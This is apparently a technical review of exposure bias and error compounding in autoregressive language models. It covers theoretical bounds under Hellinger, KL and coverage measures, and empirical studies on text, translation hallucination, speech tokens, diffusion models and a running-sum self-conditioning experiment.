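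| Tokens | Forward KL, patchy | Forward KL, biased | $D_H^2$, patchy | $D_H^2$, biased | Ratio of $D_H^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.040 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.19 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.020 | 1.26 | 63 |

With enough data, training selects the biased model at every length because its forward KL is lower. For a single token, this choice barely increases the Hellinger distance. For 100 tokens, the patchy model still produces exactly the right distribution on 99% of prompts, while the biased model produces about 64 ones per answer, compared with about 50 in the data. A total failure on a rare prompt adds to the log loss at every token, but the squared Hellinger distance on that prompt can't exceed 2, however long the answer is.

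Rohatgi and colleagues' upper bound on the factor is about $T\log W$, where $W$ is now the largest factor by which a model in the class underestimates the probability of any single next token, which is 100 in this example. With ordinary training, the factor must also increase for the guarantee to hold with higher probability. They remove that dependence by training several models on separate parts of the data and choosing among them with a more robust test. In distillation, where the teacher's probabilities are available, mixing a little of the teacher's distribution into the student's during training removes the dependence on $W$ but leaves a logarithm of $T$ and $n$. Neither change removes the factor of $T$.

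### What a better objective would cost

The information needed to avoid the factor is in the training data. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with the ρ-estimator, a method from statistics that compares each model with its strongest rival in the class. For every training sequence, it takes the ratio $r$ of the two models' probabilities for the *whole* text and scores it with

$$\tau(r)=\frac{\sqrt{1/r}-1}{\sqrt{1/r}+1},$$

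which always lies between −1 and 1. It then picks the model whose worst total against any rival is lowest. In the example with 100 tokens, the patchy model loses to the biased one by 460 nats of log loss on each rare prompt. Under $\tau$ it loses by at most 1, so its advantage on the other 99% of prompts decides the matter. The method's squared Hellinger distance is at most a constant times the best in the class, plus a term that shrinks with more data and doesn't depend on $T$.

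The ρ-estimator is impractical for large classes because its score depends on the product of all the token ratios and doesn't split into one term per token, and because it has to search over pairs of models. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no objective made of separate per-token losses can avoid a factor proportional to $T$ in general. That theorem covers a special case in which each position has its own weights and the best squared distance in the class is $2^{-T}$. For $T=100$, this is about $10^{-30}$, so multiplying it by 100 does no practical harm. Their result for the log loss is more worrying because it also applies when the best model's error is large enough to matter.

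The results on faster alternatives concern autoregressive linear models, which compute next-token scores as a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. A transformer's last layer does something similar, but its features are learned. The hardness result relies on an assumption also used in some cryptography, that no fast program can detect a hidden parity rule (whether a certain set of bits contains an even number of ones) in noisy examples. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a constant factor for these models, or even one that grows like $\log T$. This remains true if the algorithm may return a model from outside the class. The result doesn't rule out a factor like $\sqrt T$. For two-token vocabularies, an algorithm can reach $T/K$ by learning blocks of $K$ tokens together. Its running time is manageable for small fixed $K$ but rises steeply as $K$ grows.

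Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since found an efficient algorithm with a factor of at most about $\sqrt T$, or the number of parameters if that is smaller (*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*). It works for two-token linear models with bounded weights and features, and returns a model from the class. For texts of 10,000 tokens, the factor falls from the order of 10,000 to the order of 100. They call the square root the "sharp computational price" of efficient learning within the class. The hardness result of Rohatgi and colleagues alone would allow a smaller power of $T$.

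These lower bounds show that errors can grow with length in a way that more data would not fix. But they all describe the worst case. They don't establish that real text resembles the difficult examples, or that misspecification causes the errors people observe in language models.

### The same training measured in KL

Xu and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They measure both the trained model and the best model in the class by forward sequence-level KL, and assume that $\log\frac{p}{q}$ for a single next token never exceeds a constant $G$. For any $\eta>0$, the trained model's KL is then at most about $(1+\eta)$ times the smallest KL in the class, plus an estimation error proportional to

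$$\frac{T\,G\,\log(M/\delta)}{\eta\,n}.$$

The factor multiplying the best possible error no longer depends on $T$. This isn't very surprising, since the training loss is the forward KL plus a constant. With unlimited data, training would find the model in the class with the lowest forward KL, and the factor would be exactly 1. Xu and colleagues prove that with finite data, a bound with a factor of exactly 1 needs an added error term, because in the worst case there is a constant chance that the trained model's KL exceeds the best by at least a multiple of $T/\sqrt n$.

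They describe the factor of $T$ in the Hellinger results as a "metric-induced artifact". That is fair for the ratio, but changing the measure doesn't change the model that training returns. In the example of the patchy and biased models, training picks the biased one, which is the best available in KL but 63 times worse than the best available in squared Hellinger distance.

A constant factor also helps only if the quantity it multiplies is small. The biased model's forward KL is 0.04 nats for one token and 4.0 nats for 100, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to give any information. Xu and colleagues note that the best possible error typically grows with length because a distribution over longer sequences is harder to match.

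Leaving out constants and logarithms, and writing $M$ for the number of settings available at each position, the results compare like this:

| | Factor on the best error in the class | Estimation error, shared weights | Estimation error, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger distance | $T$ | $\log M/n$ | $T\log M/n$ |
| Forward sequence-level KL | constant | $T\log M/n$ | $T\log M/n$ |

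Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error in KL must grow with $T$ when each position has separate weights. Their extension to shared weights is less convincing because it relies on the argument that the true distribution might lie outside the shared class. In that case, the lower bound could reflect the class's limitations instead of a shortage of data. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a cleaner example showing that the error can grow with $T$ even with shared weights. Their model has a single parameter shared by all positions, and the class contains the true distribution. For any method that returns a member of the class, there is a data distribution for which the forward KL is at least $T/(4n)$ with probability at least 0.25.

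The difference from the Hellinger result comes from what the training data happen to leave out. Suppose one kind of prompt has probability 1/1,000 and there are 1,000 training sequences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. If the model's answers to such a prompt then have a forward KL of 0.5 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, the prompt adds 0.5 nats to the total forward KL, and twice as much if the answers are twice as long. It can add at most 0.002 to the squared Hellinger distance, whatever the answers' length.

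### Coverage

Chen and colleagues propose a third measure that ignores how badly a model does on the texts it misses. The coverage profile is the share of data texts that the model makes at least $N$ times too improbable:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(p\,\|\,q)=\Pr_{x\sim p}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\ge N\right].$$

The forward KL is the average of $\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$ over data texts, whereas coverage is the fraction of those texts for which it is at least $\log N$, so lower coverage is better despite the name. Coverage suits best-of-$N$ sampling, a common way of using language models in which the model writes $N$ answers and a checker picks the best. If good answers are $N$ times rarer under the model than in the data, it takes about $N$ times as many attempts to find one.

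The G/B model does very well by this standard. It produces all-G texts 2.5 times too rarely and underestimates no other text by a larger factor, so the coverage profile is zero from $N=3$ onward. Since 37% of its rollouts are all G's, ten rollouts will include at least one such text 99% of the time. The model's tendency to get stuck after a B is a serious fault if it has only one rollout, but a minor one if a reliable checker can discard the bad rollouts.

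Which model is better can depend on the number of attempts. Here are the patchy and biased models again, with texts of 100 tokens:

| $N$ | Patchy | Biased |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

Enough extra attempts can overcome the biased model's error, because it makes most texts only somewhat too improbable. They don't help the patchy model with rare prompts, which it almost never answers correctly.

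A small forward KL ensures good coverage, since $\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)/\log(N/e)$ for $N>e$. But if the KL grows in proportion to $T$, the number of attempts $N$ must grow exponentially with $T$ to keep this bound small. Chen and colleagues show that maximum likelihood often does much better. For autoregressive linear models with $d$ parameters, when the model class contains the true distribution, the coverage profile is at most about $d/n$ and depends on $T$ only logarithmically. The argument resembles the earlier one for Hellinger distance. A model that gives many data texts far too little probability also does so for many *training* texts, so it can't have the highest likelihood.

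They also trained models on a graph-reasoning task with three sequence lengths. The forward KL at the end of training grew in proportion to length, while coverage stayed about the same. During training, the KL kept improving even when coverage got worse. For large $N$, coverage predicted the success of best-of-$N$ sampling better than KL did.

These guarantees depend on the optimizer as well as the loss. The theorem assumes that training finds the model with the highest likelihood. Chen and colleagues prove that plain stochastic gradient descent, making one pass through the data, can produce a model whose coverage profile grows with $T$. The gradients on some prompts grow with the length of the text and force a small learning rate, which makes learning too slow on the other prompts. Normalizing the size of each update removes this dependence on length.

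The coverage guarantee also weakens when the model class doesn't contain the true distribution. The trained model's coverage may then depend on the smallest forward KL in the class, which can grow with length. Chen and colleagues avoid this for convex classes, where any mixture of two models is also in the class, but networks of a fixed size generally don't form a convex class. Their other remedy is to run a tournament after training between saved versions of a model, based on how often each makes held-out texts much less probable than a rival does. The guarantee then depends on the best coverage among the candidates, even if none of them matches the data. In the graph-reasoning experiment, the tournament picked versions that did better at best-of-$N$ sampling than the version with the lowest KL.

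## Experiments that measure exposure bias

The worst-case results allow almost any outcome in practice, so researchers have tried to measure how much worse models predict on their own prefixes than on data prefixes. This comparison needs the true next-token distribution $p$ after both kinds of prefix. Held-out text supplies one real next token for every data prefix, which is enough to estimate the average loss, but model prefixes have no real next token. In an example from Arora and colleagues, GPT-2 continued an article about the American Civil War with "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans", and no corpus shows what a Wikipedia editor would write next. If $p$ assigns a prefix zero probability, its next-token distribution after that prefix is undefined.

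Every study therefore substitutes something for $p$, such as a second language model, human ratings, a reference answer or the model's own uncertainty. The choice matters a lot. Two well-known studies generated text from the same Wikipedia corpus and reached opposite conclusions.

### Corrupted prefixes and self-recovery

If exposure bias is serious, a model should write much better after a real prefix than after one of its own. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019; published in 2021 as *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*) tested this prediction with a 16-layer transformer trained on half of WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. Each prefix began with a prompt of 20 real tokens, followed by 20 to 60 more that were either real or written by the model. The model then wrote another 20 tokens, which were scored for quality or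 diversity by BLEU and four similar measures. The score after real prefixes, divided by the score after model prefixes, was between 0.998 and 1.008, with little sign of a rise as prefixes got longer.

Those scores don't measure whether the continuation fits its prefix. A second test compared next-token distributions. This does require $p$, so He and colleagues used a language model as the data distribution. They sampled a training corpus from a 16-layer transformer and trained a 4-layer one on it. The average total variation distance between the two models' predictions was only 0.1% to 1.0% larger on the smaller model's own prefixes than on data prefixes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was 1.1% to 2.7% larger. Neither grew with prefix length, and prefixes of 80 or 100 tokens gave similar results.

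A control experiment showed that the measure could detect a large change. When the researchers shuffled the words of the real prefixes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence rose by 87% to 89%. The damage shrank as they let the model write more text after a shuffled prefix before scoring it, an effect they called self-recovery. Human raters noticed little difference either. After 60-token prefixes, they rated the quality of the continuations 3.61 out of 5 if the prefix was real and 3.59 if the model had written it. For consistency with the context, the scores were 3.93 and 3.80.

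This is good evidence that sampled prose stays fluent over short passages. But recovery here means a return to fluent writing, which is easier than correcting a false statement. After a prefix of random words, one sample included the claim that a politician had died of "mild cancer of the left foot". The ratios also divide by the error on data prefixes, which was large for the 4-layer model. Its perplexity on real Wikipedia text was 84, against 24 for the model it learned from. The same absolute increase in error would give a larger ratio for a more accurate model.

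He et al. also constructed an example with a large ratio. Each sequence has two tokens, and the first is A in half of the data but in 90% of the model's samples. The model's prediction of the second token is off by a total variation distance of 0.4 after A and is exact after B. The average distance is therefore 0.2 on data prefixes and 0.36 on the model's own prefixes, a ratio of 1.8. They argue that maximum likelihood training is unlikely to produce this model, because good predictions after B suggest that the training data contained many sequences beginning with B, and the model should then begin with B more often.

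The argument is reasonable for common prefixes, but it doesn't cover rare ones, such as those that end in B in the G/B example. Training is most likely to go wrong on rare prefixes when the model class doesn't include the true distribution. A 4-layer student probably can't represent its 16-layer teacher's distribution exactly, which makes the small measured gap more convincing.

A model can have a low ratio and still write poor text. ScratchGAN, a text generator trained without teacher forcing, mostly scored below 1, which means its predictions were closer to the data distribution on its own prefixes than on real ones. "Training Language GANs from Scratch", the paper that introduced it, acknowledges that it writes worse text than an ordinary language model. A model that ignores its prefix and draws words by frequency would also pass the test.

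### A fine-tuned GPT-2 as the oracle

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2022. They studied the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 and used a GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-103 as their stand-in for $p$, which they called the oracle. The model continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, up to a total length of 512. At each model prefix they took the forward per-step KL from the oracle to the model, and added these up over the first $l$ steps to get $R(l)$. With $\varepsilon(l)$ for the average per-step KL on data prefixes, the excess error is

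$$\frac{R(l)-l\,\varepsilon(l)}{l\,\varepsilon(l)}.$$

The excess error is zero if the model's own prefixes are no harder to continue than the data's. It was 70% with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once and looks for the most probable one, 61% with greedy decoding, and 39% with plain sampling. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, lowered it to 25%. The greedy texts were also very repetitive, with a repetition score for four-token sequences of 0.90, compared with 0.19 for plain sampling and 0.03 for human text.

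Arora and colleagues report that $R$ grew nearly quadratically with length and the excess nearly linearly. The growth in $R$ is milder than "quadratic" suggests. If the excess rises linearly to 61% at the full length, doubling the text from half that length multiplies $R$ by about 2.5, compared with 2 for purely linear growth and 4 for purely quadratic growth. For 462 generated tokens, the worst-case limit $T^2\varepsilon$ would allow an excess of about 46,000%.

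The $T^2\varepsilon$ limit assumes a loss between 0 and 1, so it doesn't strictly apply to KL divergence, which is unbounded. If the G/B model repeated a B with probability 0.999 instead of 0.9, its forward per-step KLs on its own prefixes would add up to 210 nats, while $T^2\varepsilon$ would be 132. The sum $R$ also combines forward per-step KLs with model prefixes, which makes it a crossed objective and not the divergence between the model's texts and the oracle's.

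The logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average per-step error on data prefixes, but only 0.40 with $R(l)/l$, the average error in rollouts. The first correlation is nearly true by definition, since log perplexity is that error plus the entropy of the data. The second is less informative than it looks, because the points compared are different lengths $l$ of text. Testing whether models with lower perplexity generate better text would require comparing many models. In principle, the model with lower perplexity can generate worse text, as the two G/B models with perplexities of 1.017 and 1.025 showed.

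The oracle is the weakest part of the design. It was also trained on data prefixes, so its predictions after a looping or incoherent passage are extrapolations too. If both GPT-2 models tend to continue a loop, their predictions will be similar and the measured error will be small, however bad the text is. Both might also spread their probability widely after incoherent text, which would reduce the KL between them. This could partly explain why the excess fell at the higher temperature, though nobody has tested it.

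The oracle had also trained on Wikipedia articles, while the model had not. Some of the measured error therefore comes from the difference in style between Wikipedia and the wider web. That part could grow with length simply because the continuation drifts away from its Wikipedia prompt.

These differences do much to reconcile the two studies. He and colleagues measured prefixes of up to about 100 tokens, trained both models on closely related text, and used distances with a fixed maximum. KL gives much more weight to a few terrible predictions than those distances do. In the original G/B example, the average error is 7.5 times as large on model prefixes as on data prefixes by total variation distance, and 17 times as large by forward KL. An effect of a few percent by one measure is therefore compatible with 39% by the other, although it isn't clear how much of the gap each difference explains.

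### Entropy that drifts during generation

One test needs no oracle to estimate $p$ on model prefixes. It compares a model's average loss on real text with the average entropy of its predictions when it generates. Both are computed from the model's own probabilities, and they are equal if the model matches the data distribution, so a mismatch reveals an error. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports this comparison for four models. The table gives exponentials, as perplexity does, so each number is roughly how many equally likely words the model is choosing among.

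| Model | Training corpus | On real text | In its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| CNN-LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

For GPT-2 the increase is 0.95 nats per token. Braverman and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to bound the mismatch, but the bound is weak. For 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it rules out an increase this large only if the forward KL is below about 0.000004 nats per token.

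A mismatch between a model's loss on data and the entropy of its generated text doesn't prove that the generated prefixes caused it. The G/B model has a loss of 0.017 nats per token on data and an entropy of 0.078 in its own text. But its predictions already have an average entropy of 0.056 on data prefixes, because it gives B too much probability after every G. Only the rise from 0.056 to 0.078 comes from the change of prefixes. GPT-2's results do suggest that the prefixes caused the mismatch, because the entropy of its first generated word was close to its loss on real text, and the entropy of later words rose as more of the prefix became generated text.

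Braverman and colleagues also show how to remove the mismatch. They raise the probability of every whole text to the same power, rescale the results to add up to 1, and choose the power that gives the lowest loss on real text. The entropy then matches the loss, which doesn't get worse. The rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts, so they also propose a correction that takes less computation. It adjusts the probability of each candidate word according to how uncertain the model would be about the word after it. Calibrating an LSTM lowered the exponentiated entropy of its text by around 20 points.

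The entropy test doesn't measure whether text is good. A model that draws each word at random according to its frequency writes incoherent text, but its entropy doesn't drift. Greedy decoding typically fails by getting stuck in a loop, where entropy is very low, so the test would register this failure as a fall in entropy.

### Translation of unfamiliar text

*Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) argues that the debate over exposure bias is about generalization. A model with enough capacity can match its training distribution under teacher forcing, and if it does, its own prefixes cause no problems. Poor behaviour on unseen prefixes then means that the model generalized badly from a finite corpus. Schmidt proposes that exposure bias is a failure to generalize as judged by some measure other than likelihood, usually one that nobody has stated. Another measure is needed because test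 likelihood can't distinguish good new sentences from bad ones. If neither is in the test set, probability assigned to a sensible sentence lowers the score as much as the same probability assigned to a malformed one.

The argument is consistent with the guarantees for maximum likelihood when the model class contains the true distribution. It doesn't cover misspecification, where errors can grow with length even with unlimited data. Schmidt also recommended testing models without input to translate or summarize, because a source sentence makes the model less dependent on its own earlier words. The source has this effect only if the model uses it.

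In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained a German–English translation model on medical text and tested it on medical text and four other kinds: IT, law, subtitles and the Koran. Human judges counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The better of two baselines hallucinated in 1% of medical translations and 33% of the others. It translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it" and a line from the Koran as "Do not drive or use machines".

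To see why, they took the correct translations of non-medical sentences and paired each with an unrelated medical sentence of the same length. They then measured the probability the model gave to each token, given the earlier tokens of the same sentence. The correct translations had clearly higher probabilities only in the first few positions. After that, the model gave the unrelated sentences about the same probabilities. A bad start therefore lowers the probabilities at the beginning but has almost no effect on them later, so they do little to bring the model back to the source.

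The later positions looked similar for medical sentences, but the first few tokens of the right translation had a much bigger lead, so the model rarely made an early mistake. As in the G/B example, poor predictions after a prefix do little harm if the model rarely reaches that prefix, so they mostly didn't show up in the medical test.

The same pattern explains why a more thorough beam search can give worse translations. A wider beam keeps more unlikely beginnings, and a hallucination that stays in the beam past its first few tokens can end up with the highest total score. On the non-medical text, the hallucination rate rose from 27% with a beam of 1 to 33% with a beam of 4 and 39% with a beam of 50.

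Wang and Sennrich then fine-tuned the model with minimum risk training, which samples whole translations and rewards those closer to the reference. With a beam of 4, hallucinations fell from 33% to 26%, while quality on medical text stayed the same. This is the best evidence from the period that exposure bias can do harm that doesn't show up on an ordinary test set. However, minimum risk training changes both the prefixes and the objective, so the prefixes alone may not explain the drop. Most of the hallucinations also remained, which suggests that unfamiliar input causes many of them directly.

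### When the teacher is the target

In distillation, the teacher's distribution replaces the unknown $p$, and a program can compute it after any prefix, even an unusual one. *DistillLens* (2026) therefore reuses the excess-error percentage with the teacher as the oracle.

In *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied it to models that describe images and answer questions about them. Their teachers had 7 to 8 billion parameters and their students about 1 to 2 billion. They set aside 1,000 examples with answers longer than 100 tokens and added up the forward per-step KLs, once on the dataset's answers and once on the student's own. The gap between the two sums widened as the answers got longer.

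The gap in total error can widen even if errors don't compound. If each step on the student's prefixes adds 30% more error than a step on data prefixes, the gap after 10 tokens equals the error from 3 average steps on data prefixes, and after 100 tokens it equals the error from 30, but the ratio of the two totals stays the same. The excess-error curves in the same paper, which use teacher-written answers as the baseline, show a similar pattern. For both ordinary fine-tuning and standard distillation, they rose quickly and then levelled off at around 30%. So the student predicted worse on its own prefixes, but after the initial rise its total error grew roughly in proportion to length.

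The researchers then added a training term that samples four alternative next tokens from the student after each data prefix and trains the student to match the teacher's prediction for what follows each one. The excess stayed within 10% of zero and was negative for the first part of the answer. A negative value means the student was closer to the teacher on its own prefixes than on the teacher's, so the rollout error can be less than $T\varepsilon$, contrary to the assumption behind the bounds quoted by Arora and colleagues. Training prefixes with only one student-written token were enough to remove most of the excess, which suggests that much of the original problem lay in the first step away from familiar text.

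Even when the teacher's distribution is known, exposure bias can't be safely estimated from the teacher's texts alone. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) proves an upper bound that uses only teacher prefixes, but the bound requires them to cover the prefixes that arise as generation shifts from teacher to student. If the student reaches prefixes that the teacher never produces, an average over teacher prefixes omits the student's errors there.

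### Speech tokens and diffusion models

Researchers have found the largest gaps in audio. In *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025) built models that remove noise from recordings. Each model takes the noisy recording as a sequence of tokens and generates a clean sequence one step at a time. To measure intelligibility, they automatically transcribed the cleaned recordings and the clean originals, then counted the words that differed. EnCodec and DAC produce acoustic tokens, which are designed to preserve the whole sound, while WavLM's semantic tokens keep mostly the linguistic content.

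| Tokens | True prefix | Model's own prefix | Own prefix, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec (acoustic) | 18.3% | 37.5% | 24.0% |
| DAC (acoustic) | 27.3% | 56.0% | 31.7% |
| WavLM (semantic) | 20.8% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

For both kinds of acoustic token, the word error rate roughly doubled. Della Libera and colleagues attribute this to the acoustic models predicting four tokens in parallel at each step, since one wrong token is enough to corrupt the prefix. If each token had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, at least one would be wrong in 18.5% of steps. The damage was mainly to the words, and an automatic rating of sound quality barely changed (from 3.17 to 3.15 for EnCodec).

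With EnCodec, the gap was large enough to change which model design performed better. A model that predicted all positions independently had a word error rate of 30.2%. The autoregressive model had a lower error rate when given true prefixes, but a higher one when given its own output. It regained its advantage when the researchers turned off teacher forcing for the last five passes through the training data. The last column shows these results.

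Comparing outputs with a reference has a flaw that the KL measures don't share. Even a perfect model would reproduce the reference more accurately if it could see the reference up to the previous step, because that prefix shows which of several good outputs the reference is. For speech, the noisy recording already fixes most of the words, which limits the problem. The extra training also closed 70% to 85% of the gap for the token types in the table, so most of that gap wasn't inherent in the comparison.

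The flaw is more serious for recent measurements of diffusion language models. A masked diffusion model starts with a blank answer and fills in positions over many steps, in any order. In training, its input is a real answer with some tokens hidden, but in use, its input includes tokens it filled in itself. *MemDLM* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) defines an exposure bias ratio for this case. The ratio is the loss on the reference tokens at the hidden positions when the model has filled in the visible tokens, divided by the same loss when the visible tokens are real. For a standard 7-billion-parameter model, the ratio rose steeply during generation.

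But this ratio can be large even for a model with no errors. Suppose every answer has two words, and the first is "yes" or "no" with equal probability. The second is "please" after "yes" and "thanks" after "no" 99% of the time, and the other way round 1% of the time. A model that matches these probabilities exactly has an average loss of 0.056 nats on the second word when it is given the real first word. When the model generates the first word itself, that word differs from the reference half the time, and the average loss on the reference's second word rises to 2.3 nats, so the ratio is 41.

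The mismatch also grows as more of the answer is filled in, because the text already there increasingly fixes a different wording. Some of the steep rise would therefore occur without any exposure bias. The comparison between training methods is more useful than the height of the curve. Pei and colleagues trained a second model with a simulation of the filling-in process, and its curve was much flatter on the same measure. This suggests that training affects the problem, but it doesn't show how large the problem was originally.

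### Which kinds of output suffer most

For the studies that report both errors, or a percentage that gives their ratio, we can compare the error on the model's own prefixes with the error on data, teacher or reference prefixes:

| Study | Output | Error measure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Wikipedia text, prefixes up to 60 tokens | Total variation, Jensen–Shannon | 1.00–1.03 |
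| Arora and colleagues | Wikipedia text up to 512 tokens, plain sampling | Forward KL | 1.39 |
| *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* | Answers about images | Forward KL | about 1.3 |
| Della Libera and colleagues | Speech, semantic tokens | Word errors | 1.3 |
| Della Libera and colleagues | Speech, acoustic tokens | Word errors | 2.1 |

The measures differ, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, sampled prose is at the low end, plausibly because many words would do at most points in a paragraph, and an unusual choice usually leaves a prefix that resembles something in the training data. For example, "the car" is as good a beginning as "the cat". An acoustic prefix is much more constrained. It has to match one particular recording, and if one token in a combination of four is wrong, the result may be a sound that never occurs in clean speech.

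Unfamiliar input has a similar effect for a different reason. A line of the Koran gave the medical translation model little useful information, so its output depended more on the words it had already generated, and these led it towards the medical leaflets it was trained on. The effect is also large in long, repetitive texts from greedy decoding, partly because always choosing the most likely token means the model never leaves a loop by chance.

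*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compared loss and entropy, as Braverman and colleagues did, in models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The mismatch hardly shrank with size, and larger models accumulated error at a similar rate to smaller ones, even though they predict better at every step. A simplified theory in the paper predicts this for data in which a few items are common and a great many are rare. When frequencies follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, as they roughly do for words, more data reduces the mismatch only very slowly. The result concerns uncertainty in open-ended text, and self-conditioning in tasks with a right answer could depend on model size quite differently.

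## Whether mistakes in the context cause more mistakes

In a long calculation, one wrong step can spoil the whole answer. At a debate at New York University in March 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that this dooms autoregressive language models. If each token has a probability $e$ of going wrong beyond repair, an answer of $n$ tokens is right with probability

$$(1-e)^n.$$

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that every token is right is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) credits the argument to a 2022 paper by LeCun.

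### What the formula assumes

For any model, the probability of an answer with no errors at all is

$$(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n),$$

where $h_t$ is the probability of an error at step $t$ when every earlier step was right. LeCun's formula replaces every $h_t$ with the same number $e$, which is correct if errors are independent and equally likely at every position. It also counts an answer with any error as a failure, so it assumes that the model never recovers.

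Errors are probably not independent, because they tend to cluster. Suppose half of a model's answers are careful, with errors in 1% of tokens, and half are careless, with errors in 20%. The average error rate is 10.5%. If errors were independent at that rate, 11% of 20-token answers would have none. The true figure is 41%, because most of the careful answers have no errors. As answers get longer, careful ones make up more of those still without an error, so $h_t$ falls from 10.5% towards 1%. The share of answers without an error still falls with length in this example, but more slowly than it would if errors were independent.

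Recovery can stop errors from accumulating. In the original G/B example, the model writes a B after a G with probability 0.01, so 37% of its 100-token rollouts contain no B, as LeCun's formula predicts. But the model also returns from B to G with probability 0.1, so 91% of its rollouts end in a G. If G means that a calculation is on track, 91% of calculations are on track at the end, whether they take 100 steps or 10,000.

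Miranda proposes a two-state process of this kind as the alternative to LeCun's formula. With recovery probability $r$, the share of answers that are on track approaches $r/(r+e)$ as answers get longer. Miranda suggests fitting both models to success rates at different lengths, but gives no data.

### From accuracy per step to length of task

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same algebra. They ask how many steps $H$ a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to $s$. Solving $(1-e)^H=s$ gives

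$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)}.$$

They write $p$ for the per-step accuracy $1-e$, so in their notation the formula is $\ln(s)/\ln(p)$. (In the rest of this discussion, $p$ is still the data distribution.)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate tenfold makes tasks ten times as long feasible. On a test of single steps, the same improvement, from 99% to 99.9%, is a gain of less than one percentage point. Progress on short tests can therefore seem to level off while the feasible length of a task keeps doubling. The last column shows how much shorter the horizon is when high reliability is needed. A model with a horizon of 693 steps at 50% success has a horizon of only 10 at 99%.

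### The running-sum experiment

The formula holds only if the error rate is constant, and Sinha and colleagues tested whether it is. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user sent one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so a model could fail only by carrying out the steps incorrectly.

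The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, all answering without written reasoning. Except for the two smallest, every model was almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its conversations within 15 turns. By the horizon formula, its average accuracy over those turns was at most about 95.5%. The first turn is an easy baseline because the total starts at zero, so the model doesn't have to do any addition.

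Sinha and colleagues also measured turn accuracy, which counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its own previous total. Suppose the total should be 40 but the model says 41, and the next word is worth 5. A reply of 46 then counts as correct, although the true total is 45, so an old mistake doesn't lower the score again just by staying in the total. Turn accuracy still fell as the conversations went on.

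The decline could come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured turn accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even with an error-free history, which is an effect of length. It fell further as they raised the share of errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

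Increasing model size reduced the loss of accuracy over long histories, but not the loss caused by earlier mistakes. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) had almost perfect accuracy at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but their accuracy dropped when it contained mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is a side effect of learning from context. Training rewards a model for predicting the likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. In the example of the careful and careless answers, the first token has a 10.5% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the answer is careless with probability 95%, and the chance of an error at the second token rises to 19%. If the first token is right, that chance falls to 9.5%.

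A model that reproduces these probabilities exactly has a KL divergence of zero from its data and no exposure bias, but its mistakes still make further mistakes more likely. Self-conditioning can therefore occur without exposure bias. Some of it may be accurate prediction of error-prone text, even though the user wanted correct sums. This also fits the finding about size, because a larger model should be better at detecting what kind of text it is continuing.

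However, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed within 15 turns. That measurement counts only conversations with no mistakes so far, so the model has no earlier mistake to condition on. Self-conditioning changes only the number of mistakes after the first. It matters when partly correct work has value, or when the model can still recover.

### Thinking before answering

By contrast, Qwen3 models that reason before each reply had about the same accuracy at turn 100 at every error rate, even when all the earlier replies were wrong.

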